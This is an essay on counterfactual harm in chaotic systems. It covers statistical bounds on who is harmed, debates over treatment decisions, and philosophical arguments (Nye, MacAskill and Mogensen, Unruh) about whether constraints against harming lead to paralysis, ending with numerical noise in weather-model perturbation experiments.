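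H = p1 (1 − p0)

Chaos makes independence plausible but does not guarantee it. In the doubling model of weather described earlier, the two histories always end either 0.2 or 0.8 apart after ten doublings, so anyone who knew one could calculate the other. Two values that far apart cannot both lie in the narrow band that produces a storm, so the crossing brings on a storm in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 × 0.97 = 2.91 per cent under independence. If the size of the initial shift is also uncertain by about a thousandth, the gap spreads over the whole interval and the outcomes become independent. For a rare harm, it hardly matters whether the outcomes are independent, as long as the same person seldom suffers the harm in both histories.

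Beckers (2025) gives another argument for independence in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. If a model includes every relevant cause and still leaves something to chance, he argues, the outcomes of different actions must be independent in that model. But if the world is deterministic, the exact state of the air is itself a relevant cause, and including it leaves nothing to chance. The case for independence in weather and traffic therefore rests mainly on mixing.

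Other assumptions can give the opposite answer. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) combines trials with different base rates. It assumes that people who would have escaped the harm under the baseline face the same risk from the act in every trial, and that people who would have suffered it also face a constant risk across trials. Suppose that two towns have yearly accident-death risks of 1 and 2 in 10,000, and that robots crossing the streets change neither risk. The equations then have only one solution, in which the same people die with and without the robots, so the robots harmed nobody, whereas under independence they harmed nearly every victim. The towns' death records fit both conclusions equally well. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) needs only one trial but adds two assumptions about a characteristic people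 had before treatment.

### A million people

Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in an accident this year, and an act changes who meets whom on the road without changing this risk. On average, 100 people die whether or not the agent acts. If a person's fate with the act is independent of their fate without it, they have a 1 in 100 million chance of dying in both cases, so the expected number of such people is 0.01. Almost all of the 100 victims would therefore have lived if the agent had not acted, and about 100 other people would have died. A second act changes who meets whom and also raises everyone's risk by a tenth.

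| Expected number of people | Risk unchanged | Risk raised by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Die if the agent acts | 100 | 110 |
| Die under the baseline | 100 | 100 |
| Excess deaths | 0 | 10 |
| Die only if the agent acts, under independence | 99.99 | 109.99 |
| Die only under the baseline, under independence | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Range for those killed, without independence | 0 to 100 | 10 to 110 |

On the counterfactual comparative account, the harmless-looking act kills about 100 people and the dangerous one about 110. The two totals are close, although only the second act makes the year more dangerous.

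The count also depends on how long the disturbance has had to spread. In the first minutes after the act, nearly everyone would meet the same fate with or without it, so the number counted as killed by the act is close to zero. As the histories with and without the act diverge, they share fewer victims, and the count approaches the full number of deaths, even though nobody's risk has changed.

Differences in personal risk change this little. If 100,000 reckless drivers bore all the risk, at 1 in 1,000 each, the expected number of people who die in both histories would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, and the act would still kill 99.9. The number killed by the act would drop noticeably only if the risk fell on a very small group. With 1,000 people at a risk of 1 in 10 each, about 10 would die in both histories and the act would kill 90.

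Lawyers and doctors often start from a particular victim and ask whether the act was to blame. Statisticians use the *probability of necessity*, the chance that a harm which followed an action would not have happened without it. It equals H divided by p1. Under independence this is

p1 (1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − p0

so p1 drops out. For each of the 110 people who die after the dangerous act, the probability is 99.99 per cent. It is also 99.99 per cent for each of the 100 who die after the act that changes no odds, and it would be the same for the 50 victims of an act that halved the number of deaths. The result measures how rare the harm is, not how dangerous the act was. If someone has an 80 per cent chance of catching a cold this winter anyway, the probability of necessity for that cold is only 20 per cent.

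Without independence, we can infer little about any individual from the two death rates. Dividing the bounds on H by p1 gives a range from 0 to 1 for the act that changes no odds and from 1/11 to 1 for the dangerous act. The 1/11 is the number of excess deaths as a share of all deaths, a measure that courts and climate scientists also use.

### Excess cases and people made worse off

In the 1980s Greenland and Robins warned epidemiologists not to confuse excess cases with cases in which an exposure played a part. Excess cases are the cases an exposed group has beyond the number it would have had without the exposure. An exposure can play a part in many more. Suppose air pollution brings a man's heart attack forward from age 75 to 68. By age 80 he has had one heart attack either way, so he is not an excess case, although the pollution contributed to his illness. In the example of the million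 people, the dangerous act causes 10 excess deaths but may have played a part in all 110.

Kallus thinks an average effect can hide harm to individuals. In his main example, a company tests a new version of a website, and half of the users click, the same share as on the old version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and put off the other half. If the two responses are independent, a quarter of the users would click on the old version but not on the new one. Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'". This is persuasive if users have lasting tastes, since the company may be losing the same people again and again. For road deaths in a chaotic city, the same reasoning would mean that no act could be called harmless.

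Kallus's bounds are more helpful than this verdict, because he calculates them separately for groups that the data can tell apart. The lower bound adds up the increases in risk and ignores the decreases:

lower bound = average over groups of max(0, p1 − p0)

Suppose the robots' routes push traffic from the south of the city to the north. The risk rises by a tenth for the 500,000 people in the north and falls by a tenth for the 500,000 in the south. The total stays at 100 deaths, but the north now has 55 instead of 50, so the lower bound is 5. The lower bound is still zero for an act that changes who has accidents but not anyone's risk. The upper bound stays at 100 in both cases unless the data can identify people who are more likely than not to die, which accident statistics can't do.

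The lower bound therefore counts harm to a particular neighbourhood but not redrawn outcomes. But its value depends on how finely one divides people. If each group contained a single exact state of the traffic, every risk would be 0 or 1 and the lower bound would rise to nearly 100. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest a natural limit. When they judge a treatment, they consider only features measured beforehand for which the investigator knows whether the treatment helps or hurts. This allows dividing people by whether they live in the north, but not by whether they will cross the lorry's path in four months.

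### The dispute over treatment decisions

In medicine, the disagreement is about which patients to treat. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl hold that doctors should ideally treat only patients for whom the treatment makes the difference between recovery and illness. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, summarise this view and call it "dangerously misguided". They want doctors to compare only recovery rates. If 49 per cent of similar patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without, doctors should treat all of them. The treatment may harm between 0 and 21 per cent of these patients, but no other policy based on the same information would lead to more recoveries. Any rule that sometimes gives different advice therefore leads to more deaths, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how such a rule could be ethical.

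Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish "counterfactual harm", where a patient does worse than they would have without treatment, from "interventionist harm", where the treatment lowers the average welfare of patients with the same relevant features. A doctor who chooses between two equally good treatments will cause some counterfactual harm either way. Yet nobody accuses her of violating the standard of care, which Sarvet and Stensrud take as evidence that medical ethics does not use the counterfactual definition.

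Mueller and Pearl replied with an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. That analysis combined a trial with records of what patients chose for themselves, which can carry information about their health. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used these records. The two analyses always agree on whether there is harm if both use the records. Such records would not help with the million people, because the death rate is 1 in 10,000 whatever people or robots chose in the past. The lower bound on the number killed therefore stays at zero.

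For outcomes such as life and death, the two approaches recommend the same decisions as long as a life lost counts as much as a life saved. They can diverge when someone gives harm more weight than benefit, as Richens and colleagues do. Several statisticians defend such a weighting as a version of the rule "first, do no harm".

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) show what can then go wrong in *Russian roulette*. A player has to fire a revolver at himself with one bullet in its six chambers, and someone offers to replace it with a revolver that has one bullet in seven chambers. The replacement lowers his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two spins are independent, there are 42 equally likely combinations. In six of them the new gun spares a player whom the old one would have killed, and in five it kills a player whom the old one would have spared. If each death caused by the switch counts twice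 as much as each life saved, the switch scores 6 − 10 = −4, and the player should keep the more dangerous gun. By the same arithmetic, he should accept a replacement only if it has more than eleven chambers.

For rare deaths, the weighted rule allows a safety measure only if it reduces the risk from p0 to below about p0/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the measure must prevent about half of the 100 accident deaths. With λ = 100, the highest value Richens and colleagues try for the drug, it must prevent about 99.

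Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the extra weight on harm, but apply it only after calculating each person's chance of survival under each option. Any loss in that chance would then get the extra weight. The new revolver raises everyone's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so under this rule it harms nobody. The table scores the act for the million people under each competing rule, in units of one life saved. A positive score favours the act.

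| Rule | Deaths stay at 100 | Deaths rise to 110 | Deaths fall to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected number of survivors | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| People spared minus people killed | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| People spared minus twice the people killed | −100 | −120 | −80 |
| Change in each person's chances, with losses doubled | 0 | −20 | +10 |

Dawid and Senn would be indifferent to an act that leaves deaths at 100, and so would Sarvet and Stensrud, and a follower of Mueller and Pearl who weighed benefit and harm equally. Someone who assumes independence and counts each killing twice would reject all three acts, even the one that prevents ten deaths. She would also reject all three if she prepared for the worst case instead of assuming independence, because the bounds allow for about as many killings as independence implies.

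Considering the chances first is not always right. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a snakebite antidote that fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and a rival antidote that fails in the seventh with another, unrelated condition. The numbers match those for the revolvers, but here the outcome depends on a lasting trait of each patient, so one can say that switching antidotes sacrifices the people with the second condition. They also consider a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 and could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is already fixed, but nothing that matters distinguishes the groups, so they think it could make sense to treat the outcome as random. The victims of a reshuffled year of traffic resemble these customers more than they resemble the snakebite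 patients.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, comparing options person by person can lead a decision-maker to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for five sixths |
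| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for one sixth |

If the outcomes are independent, strong antibiotics leave 58 per cent of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave 58 per cent better off than strong ones, but weak antibiotics leave 69 per cent worse off than no treatment. A doctor who kept switching to whichever option harmed fewer patients would never settle on one. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a doctor who compared averages on this scale would be indifferent among them. Sawant and Stensrud stress that a different scale would give a different order, but any fixed scale gives a consistent one. A robot choosing among several routes could get stuck in the same cycle if it counted injuries of different severity person by person.

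Comparing probabilities can distinguish the two drugs with which Richens and colleagues began, even though both leave 20 per cent of patients dead, if each cause of death is counted separately. The risky drug raises the chance of death by poisoning from zero to 20 per cent, while the safe drug poisons nobody. A doctor can therefore explain her preference for the safe drug by the excess risk of poisoning, without knowing which patients would have recovered by themselves. Separating causes of death still does not count the pedestrian's death as harm, because beyond the predictability horizon even a death under a lorry on that particular corner is about as likely if the robot waits as if it crosses.

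## Does a rule against doing harm then forbid every action?

Anyone who gives harm more weight than benefit may have to reject an act that reduces the number of deaths, as the example of the revolvers showed. Ordinary morality gives harm similar weight, since most people think it wrong to kill a healthy man for his organs, even to save five patients. Philosophers call such a restriction a constraint on doing harm. Consequentialists reject constraints, and many people who accept one would still allow killing one person to save billions.

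A constraint against doing harm becomes much harder to follow if agents count as causing the harms and benefits that result from their actions' chaotic effects. A trip to the supermarket would then kill some people and save others, and someone who accepts the constraint cannot simply offset the deaths with the lives saved.

### Killing, letting die and saving

In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to a beach to save five people from the incoming tide. Only a narrow track will get you there in time, and somebody on it cannot get out of your way. Most people believe that you may not drive over her, even though the five will drown if you don't.

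The doctrine of doing and allowing is part of the explanation. It holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing the same harm. But as the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out, driving on would also actively benefit the five, and the doctrine does not explain why this benefit fails to make up for the death. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore add a harm-benefit asymmetry, which holds that the reasons against harming one person are stronger than the reasons for benefiting another by the same amount.

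MacAskill and Mogensen reject the idea of restoring the balance by giving extra credit for benefits that one confers personally. They give another case, in which you can either use the only vial of a drug to save one patient or leave it for somebody else, who will save five with it. If rescues you performed yourself counted several times over, you should save the one patient, which is plainly wrong.

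A drive that changes which 100 people die shows how these principles work together. If you drive, 100 people die who would have lived, and 100 others live who would have died. If you stay at home, you allow the second hundred to die. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five must count a killing as worse than five deaths she merely allows. The table assumes she counts it as bad as six such deaths.

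| | Deaths | Rescues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, driving or staying | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Believer in the asymmetries, driving | −600 | +100 | −500 |
| Believer in the asymmetries, staying | −100 | +100 | 0 |

Consequentialists can ignore the unforeseeable effects of their acts because these cancel out when they compare one act with another. The philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects leave consequentialists with no idea which acts are right. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that in simple cases they can apply a principle of indifference. If nothing suggests that a remote death is more likely to follow from one act than from the other, they may treat it as equally likely after both.

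For someone who believes in the asymmetries, the same equal odds of killing and saving people count against driving, and her groceries would have to be worth 500 lives to justify the trip. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument notes that a slight surplus of rescues would not help her either. If harms weighed six times as much as benefits, the drive would have to save six people for each one it killed.

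### Nye's hermit

Nye argues in *Chaos and Constraints* (2014) that anyone who accepts a constraint on harming must stop sustaining her own life. He imagines a hermit who tends his garden with as little effort as possible and then curls up again. Over a lifetime, the hermit still makes millions of small movements. Nye thinks it virtually certain that some of them will cause disasters such as tornadoes and that others will prevent them, and he sees no reason to expect more deaths than rescues.

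If N people die because of the hermit's movements, about N others live because of them, and the hermit also survives by moving. Staying alive therefore kills N people and saves about N + 1. A constraint that forbids killing one person to save five also forbids this, even though the killer is among those saved. Taking one person's organs to save two people would be just as wrong if you were one of the two.

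Someone who gave most of a large income to charity might save hundreds or thousands of people, but Nye expects the side effects of even such a life to kill far more over the rest of history. The constraint would therefore require everyone to waste away or commit suicide. Nye considers this absurd and concludes that there are no constraints on harming.

A defender could try to narrow the constraint to exclude butterfly effects, for example by applying it only to harm that the agent intends. Nye replies that a surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs to save five patients does not, strictly speaking, intend her death, since her death does nothing to save the five and he would be glad if she survived. On a strict reading, the narrower constraint would therefore permit the very act that it exists to forbid. On a looser reading, the surgeon intends harm because he intends to do something to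 her body. But a driver who runs over a person trapped in the road, to bring medicine to five others, has no such intention. If you could save five patients either by taking one person's organs or by running over four trapped people on the way to fetch a drug, the constraint would require you to run over the four. Nye calls this justification "preposterously narcissistic", since three more people die so that the agent can avoid intending harm.

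He uses similar cases to argue against a constraint that covers only direct harm or harm to people the agent can identify. To save five people from drowning, you can drive over a platform that crushes one person, or over another that crushes four through a machine with hundreds of moving parts. To stop a dictator from shooting five prisoners, you can shoot one person yourself, or press a button that picks four people from a database of everyone in the world and sends robots to kill them. In both cases the narrower constraint favours killing four people instead of one, though neither the number of moving parts nor the victims' anonymity is a good reason to accept three more deaths.

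These cases show that neither distance nor anonymity excuses a killing. However, every option in them raises somebody's risk of death. The four people under the platform were safe until you chose that road. The button raises the risk for each of some eight billion people by about one in two billion, which adds up to four deaths. Someone who defends the constraint but limits it to harms that the action made more likely can therefore agree with Nye about all his cases and still exclude the tornado. Nye himself writes that distance matters only for what it indicates about the risk of causing harm.

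Nye discusses probability mainly in a note. Other philosophers had proposed that a constraint should apply only when the probability of causing harm exceeds some threshold. Nye answers that anyone who stays alive is so likely to cause harm that she will exceed any threshold. This is a good answer if the threshold concerns the chance that somebody, somewhere, will die because of what she did, but it fails against a rule about how much her action changes each person's chance of dying.

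### The Dice of Fortuna

MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar conclusion from the effects of traffic on who is born, without relying on the weather. Their Paralysis Argument, a 2019 working paper published in a journal in 2021, starts with an imaginary pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. You don't know how many sides they have or what numbers are on them. If you shake the box, the dice save a life if the total is below average and kill someone if it is average or above. Either way, you receive one dollar. They think that on standard non-consequentialist views you clearly ought not to shake the box, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing.

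MacAskill and Mogensen consider an ordinary drive closely analogous. To make the comparison exact, they use the philosopher Seth Lazar's method for applying constraints under uncertainty. The agent ranks the possible outcomes by how strongly her moral reasons favour them, and the description of each outcome includes whether she did the harm or merely allowed it. She then weights each outcome by its probability and picks the act with the best average. If some remote harm is as likely after driving as after staying at home, driving has the worse average, because she would have done the harm by driving but only allowed it by staying at home. Repeating the comparison for every remote effect leads to the conclusion that she should do as little as possible. They present this conclusion as a reason to doubt the principles that lead to it, and do not recommend acting on it.

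### Effects too remote to count

Lenman suggested that an agent should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" could mean here. It cannot require certainty, since that would excuse reckless driving. Nor can it just mean that the effect's probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose pressing a button would give you a small benefit but has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. If you then learned that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, you should reconsider. The size of a harm therefore matters as well as its probability, and the Paralysis Argument already takes both into account.

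Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, gives a related example in which someone tips an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn into poison. She cannot tell who will drink the water, or when, but she can foresee that there will be victims, and that is enough to make the act wrong. Unruh also considers whether people have a general permission to impose small risks, because without it they could not even light a gas oven and would have little authority over their own bodies and belongings. But such a permission would not cover living an ordinary life, because the chance that doing so will lead to somebody's death in the distant future is close to one.

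Another reply is that a person does no harm if someone else's free choice comes between her act and the injury. The child born because of your drive may grow up to be a careless driver, but on this view any crash is his doing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that a competitor will supply them if he refuses. He ought to refuse, although the dictator and her soldiers would do the killing. They add that nobody hesitates to say that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, although both acted through other people.

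Some theories of doing and allowing set conditions on every link between the act and the harm. In a chain of millions of links, at least one will probably fail to meet them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond by imagining an illusionist's box full of machinery that nobody understands. If you press its button, the person in the middle of the front row of the audience dies. You have obviously killed her, even though nobody knows whether every step inside the box meets the conditions.

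They also expect that, for hundreds or thousands of years, the victims will include people who would have existed without the act. A child who exists because of your drive, for example, will share the roads with such people. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore reject the suggestion that the victims will soon all be people who owe their existence to the act and so cannot have been left worse off by it.

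The button, the well and the illusionist's box all make somebody's death more likely, as Nye's platforms do. They show that a harm can count even if it is improbable, unspecified or brought about in a mysterious way, but they do not show whether it counts when the action has not changed its probability. Of these examples, only the arms trader's sale leaves the victims' risk unchanged.

### When nobody's prospects get worse

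An act can be judged *ex ante*, by the risks at the time of acting, or *ex post*, by how things turned out. Judged *ex ante*, your drive gives nobody reason to object, because any given person is as likely to gain from its remote effects as to lose, and you get your groceries. One might conclude that an act is permissible whenever it worsens nobody's prospects and improves somebody's.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance controlled by AI. When the ambulance is rushing patients to hospital, the AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if running her over will save a larger number of people on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to need an ambulance and to cross the road in front of one, so the purchase improves everybody's chance of survival. But they think it would be wrong for the town to buy it,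 for the same reason that it would be wrong to drive over the person on the track to the beach.

They consider the objection that the town is using a machine to do what a human driver may not do. They don't think this explains the verdict, because the town might want the vehicle because it is more efficient, or the law might require all vehicles to be self-driving. If they are right, equal or better overall prospects are not enough to make a harmful act permissible.

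### Whether sitting still is also a doing

The Paralysis Argument assumes that a person who sits at home merely allows whatever follows. On the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's account, however, you make something happen, rather than allow it, if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Holding perfectly still rules out nearly all of them. Since the particular history that follows depends on your holding still, you would be making it happen too, and the rule against doing harm would no longer favour staying at home.

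MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on your stillness even if no single event in it does. In their example, three events all occur if you sit still, but only two of them occur under each alternative. Each event would have happened under most alternatives, so you merely allowed it. But if you sit still and a particular pedestrian dies months later, she would have lived in almost every case in which you moved. Her death does depend on your stillness, so by Bennett's account you brought it about.

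In their other reply, they question the account itself. Suppose that if Henry lies still in a sealed room, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Most people would say that by lying still, Henry lets Bill die. In a version by the philosopher Warren Quinn, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people as long as he does not move. Quinn thinks Henry may stay where he is, which would be surprising if keeping still amounted to killing Bill. But suppose an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you get up. Staying there would count as killing her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are unsure what makes this case different, but they leave it to their opponents to show that ordinary stillness resembles it.

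Unruh doubts that winning this point would help defenders of constraints. If every option counts as doing harm, they should presumably try to do as little harm as possible, which could require devoting their lives to the welfare of future people. Nye considers views on which even breathing counts as doing harm. On those views, wasting away quietly would not be enough, and people might have to kill themselves to reduce the disturbance they cause.

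MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution also leads to a life devoted to the future. They argue that an act's remote harms outweigh its benefits only when those benefits are small and near at hand. An attempt to prevent human extinction could be permissible because it aims at a benefit as large as the future itself. Buying milk would then be permissible only as part of a life devoted to the future. They accept that this is extraordinarily demanding, but add that consequentialism demands the same.

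### Unruh's test

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) argues that defenders of constraints need not accept such demands. She proposes that when behaviour increases nobody's ex ante risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. This reduces the weight of each killing in the drive that redraws 100 deaths from six to one. Driving and staying then both score zero, so the benefit of getting groceries can tip the choice towards driving.

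Unruh's 2020 thesis develops the idea with rocks on a motorway bridge. If Ann puts a rock on the railing, from which it is likely to fall, she endangers drivers who were safe before. If she finds a rock there and leaves it, she merely allows the danger. She might instead replace the rock with an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits a car, Ann has done harm, and the old rock would probably have missed that driver. Yet the drivers faced the same risk before she arrived. Unruh concludes that replacing the rock is much easier to justify than putting one there, and that ordinary acts resemble the replacement. She compares these acts with cases in which someone will suffer a harm whatever the agent does. Many non-consequentialists already accept that the reason against acting is weaker in such cases.

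The case most similar to the drive involves vaccines. An officer in charge of an urgent mass vaccination knows that some vials are contaminated and will cause the disease. A second store holds the same vaccine with the same share of contaminated vials, and using it would save a little paperwork. Switching will almost certainly make some people ill who would have stayed healthy, and keep others healthy who would have fallen ill. Unruh thinks the officer may switch. If she is right, a choice is not wrong merely because the person making it knows it will produce victims.

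She still thinks the victims can have claims. In her view, we should decide which acts to prohibit from the ex ante perspective and whom to compensate from the ex post perspective. Two drivers who speed equally dangerously had equally strong reasons to slow down, even if only one of them hits somebody and has to pay. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that people also confuse these perspectives when they believe that a requirement of "harm to others" can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Where people expect to owe compensation, Unruh wants them to take reasonable precautions or set up a fund in advance. Nobody can do this for the unknown victims of a drive to the supermarket, and each precaution would itself change later outcomes.

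The arms trader is a harder case for Unruh, because his sale does not raise the victims' risk either. She discusses a simpler version in which another gunman will shoot the victim if you don't. You clearly should not shoot. She suggests that people think so because they can never quite believe the victim had no chance of survival, and shooting might remove that chance. Likewise, if the trader refused to sell, a competitor might fail to deliver the weapons. This explanation becomes less convincing the more certain it is that the victim would be killed anyway. A defender of the test could add a separate rule against knowingly taking part in a particular killing, which would cover both the arms sale and the shooting. The supermarket driver would not break this rule, because nobody can say which death her drive will contribute to.

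### Kinds of harm and the information behind a risk

Unruh applies her constraint to each kind of harm separately, so the ambulance fails her test even though it raises everyone's chance of survival. On her view, a company may not sell a product that raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount, because it would still be giving some people the first cancer. The ambulance likewise makes people more likely to be run over, even though it makes them less likely to die for lack of treatment. Unruh would allow the town to buy an additional ordinary ambulance and train its drivers better, if the training reduced the risk of being hit by as much as the extra vehicle increased it.

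This answer depends on how one classifies harms. If the only category is death on the road, the machine-driven ambulance passes the test after all. Redrawn outcomes do not have this problem, because your drive does not change the odds of even a narrowly described kind of death. The only relevant category whose probability rises is "death that results from this drive", which is impossible if you stay at home. Unruh has to exclude categories that mention the agent's own act. She does so in effect by arguing that the prospect of becoming a harm-doer gives no additional reason against acting.

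The Dice of Fortuna, which Unruh does not discuss in her thesis, show that the test's result can depend on the information used to estimate each person's risk. MacAskill and Mogensen do not say whom the dice might kill or save. Suppose that any victim would be a random person somewhere on earth, and anyone saved would be someone drowning at that moment. To an agent who knows nothing about anybody, each person's chance of death is about the same whether or not she shakes the box. But someone who can see who is drowning can tell who stands to gain and who stands to lose. If half of all rolls kill, everyone on dry land faces an extra risk of about one in sixteen billion, and the test forbids shaking the box. The test also forbids this if death by enchanted dice counts as a separate kind of harm.

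Suppose instead that the dice kill and save people only by rearranging next year's traffic, so nobody could find out beforehand who is more likely to benefit. Unruh's test allows you to shake the box for a dollar. Those who find this hard to accept will have to explain why it is any worse than driving to the supermarket for milk, which also rearranges future traffic.

The test therefore needs a rule about whose information counts. If it uses only what the agent believes, she can make any act permissible by refusing to look. If it uses the exact state of a deterministic world, driving raises some particular people's risk from 0 to 1, and paralysis returns. Steuwer, in *One by one moral theory*, discounts risks only by their objective probability, which avoids rewarding ignorance. But in a deterministic world, this still requires saying which facts an objective probability leaves out. A workable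 standard includes everything that someone in the agent's position could find out before acting, with effort in proportion to the danger. By that standard, the people in the water count as different from those on land, but the victims of next year's traffic do not yet differ from anyone else.

Even this standard depends heavily on whether we know who will be harmed. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral importance to information about identity that should not matter. For example, a lottery that will sacrifice one of a thousand people to benefit all the others may improve everybody's prospects before the draw. Once the organisers know who will be sacrificed, going ahead becomes wrong, whoever it is. They could have predicted this before the draw, which suggests that the lottery was already objectionable. Unruh's test treats each kind of harm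 separately, so it takes into account that the lottery raises everyone's risk of being sacrificed. This makes it safer than a rule that considers only overall prospects.

### Bracketing what one cannot estimate

Unruh's test works best when the odds are equal, but outside simple physical systems nobody can show that they are. A driver may have no idea whether a busier road today makes fatal accidents in eighty years slightly more or less likely. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for consequentialists to decide in such cases. It represents this ignorance by a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An agent is clueless about an effect if some probabilities in the range favour the act and others count against it. In "bottom-up bracketing", she sets aside the people she is clueless about and decides by the effects on everyone else. A donor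 could then buy malaria nets for the good they do now, without knowing how they will affect the distant future.

Bracketing is not enough for an agent who accepts the asymmetries. Suppose her drive is as likely to kill a future person as to save him, with probability q in each case. If killing has a weight of six, the effect on him counts as −6q + q, or −5q. This number is negative whenever q is above zero, so she is not clueless about it and may not set it aside. For bracketing to remove the cases in which nobody knows whether the risk rises or falls, she would have to work out the change in each person's risk first and apply the extra weight afterwards, as Unruh's test in effect requires.

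Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, has objected that bracketing needs a privileged way of dividing up effects. Suppose an act benefits Ana by 2 units. Its effect on Ben may be anything from −6 to +4, and its effect on Carla anything from −7 to +3, but the two effects always add up to −3. An agent who goes person by person is clueless about Ben and Carla, sets both aside, and acts for Ana's sake. If she instead treats Ben and Carla as one household, she knows that the household loses 3, so the total is −1 and she should not act.

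The verdict could change again if one divided a life into years or moments, although individual people may seem the natural units. This difficulty disappears where each person's risk is exactly the same under both options, because the differences are all zero and add up to zero however one groups them. Bracketing is thus least reliable when the odds may differ and the agent cannot tell in which direction, which is when she would need it most.

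### Bans that no benefit can outweigh

Nye wrote about constraints that large benefits can override, because other philosophers had already argued that absolute constraints lead to paralysis whenever there is any risk. An absolute ban forbids causing serious harm whatever the benefit. A lexical ban ranks options by the harm they cause and considers benefits only to break ties. A person, a company or a delivery robot can follow either kind. Whether the ban then forbids every action depends mostly on what "causing" means.

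If harm means that somebody dies who would otherwise have lived, redrawn deaths count as harm. Under an absolute ban, a robot that treats waiting as harmless would then never leave its depot, even to deliver blood to a hospital, because no number of lives saved could outweigh the deaths. If the robot did not treat waiting as harmless, the ban would forbid waiting as well as driving, and its behaviour would depend on what its designers had specified for situations in which every option is forbidden. Ignoring harms below some probability would not help, for the reason Nye gave, as long as the threshold applies to the chance of causing a death anywhere at any time.

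If "causing" means raising somebody's risk, redrawn deaths no longer count, but an absolute ban is still too strict. Every delivery slightly increases the chance of hitting a cyclist, just as lighting a gas oven slightly increases the chance of an explosion. A usable ban has to tolerate some increase in risk. Without that tolerance, a lexical ban would let a difference of one death in a billion deliveries outweigh every benefit. Since estimates of two equal risks almost never come out exactly equal, whether the robot moved could then depend on errors in the estimates.

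## How can a change in the odds be told apart from chaotic variation?

A rule that counts only raised risks requires an estimate of how probable a harm is if the agent acts and how probable it is under the baseline. Only one outcome actually happens, so engineers and meteorologists rely on simulations. But in a chaotic system, a simulation with the action will differ in many places from one without it, even if the action changes no probabilities.

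Suppose that on a certain day next month, each of 1,000 towns has a 3 per cent chance of a severe storm, whether or not the robot crosses the street today. An engineer simulates the month once with the crossing and once without it. If the two runs have fully diverged, they disagree about any given town with a probability of 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8 per cent. On average, 29 towns have a storm only in the run with the crossing, and another 29 have one only in the run without it. A map of the first group would make the crossing look harmful, although it changed no town's risk. Agreement between the runs doesn't show that the risk is unchanged, either. If the crossing doubled each town's risk to 6 per cent, the runs would still agree about any given town 91 per cent of the time.

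### Numerical noise in weather models

Simulations can also differ for reasons that do not exist in the atmosphere. Meteorologists often change one thing in a weather model, such as the soil moisture in one region, run the model again and treat the differences as effects of the change. *Seeding Chaos* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) reports a flaw in this method, found in work with the Weather Research and Forecasting Model. Any change, anywhere in the model, sent tiny differences through all its variables at many times the speed of sound. This seems to happen because the way the model approximates the equations of motion lets a numerical error jump across many grid points in each time step.

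Ancell's poster, *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, describes a simulation that starts on 20 May 2013. Ten minutes after a change in soil moisture, the temperature differed by about 0.2 degrees at the site and did not differ 1,000 km away. After 40 minutes, the temperature 2,000 km away differed by about a hundred-thousandth of a degree. The numerical noise travelled at 3,800 km/h, roughly three times the speed of sound, which is too fast for any physical effect of the soil. Within two to three hours, distant rainfall also began to differ.

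The noise grows quickly where moist air rises and forms clouds. Ancell and colleagues found that within a day it can produce differences as large as a region of heavy rain or a rotating thunderstorm. They could not remove it with digital filtering or numerical diffusion, two techniques for smoothing a simulation. Someone studying irrigation could therefore wrongly conclude that watered fields had set off a storm a thousand miles away. *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (2018), by the same researchers, proposes two statistical methods to separate systematic responses from this noise. One extracts the main spatial patterns from the differences, and the other estimates how sensitive a forecast is to its starting conditions.

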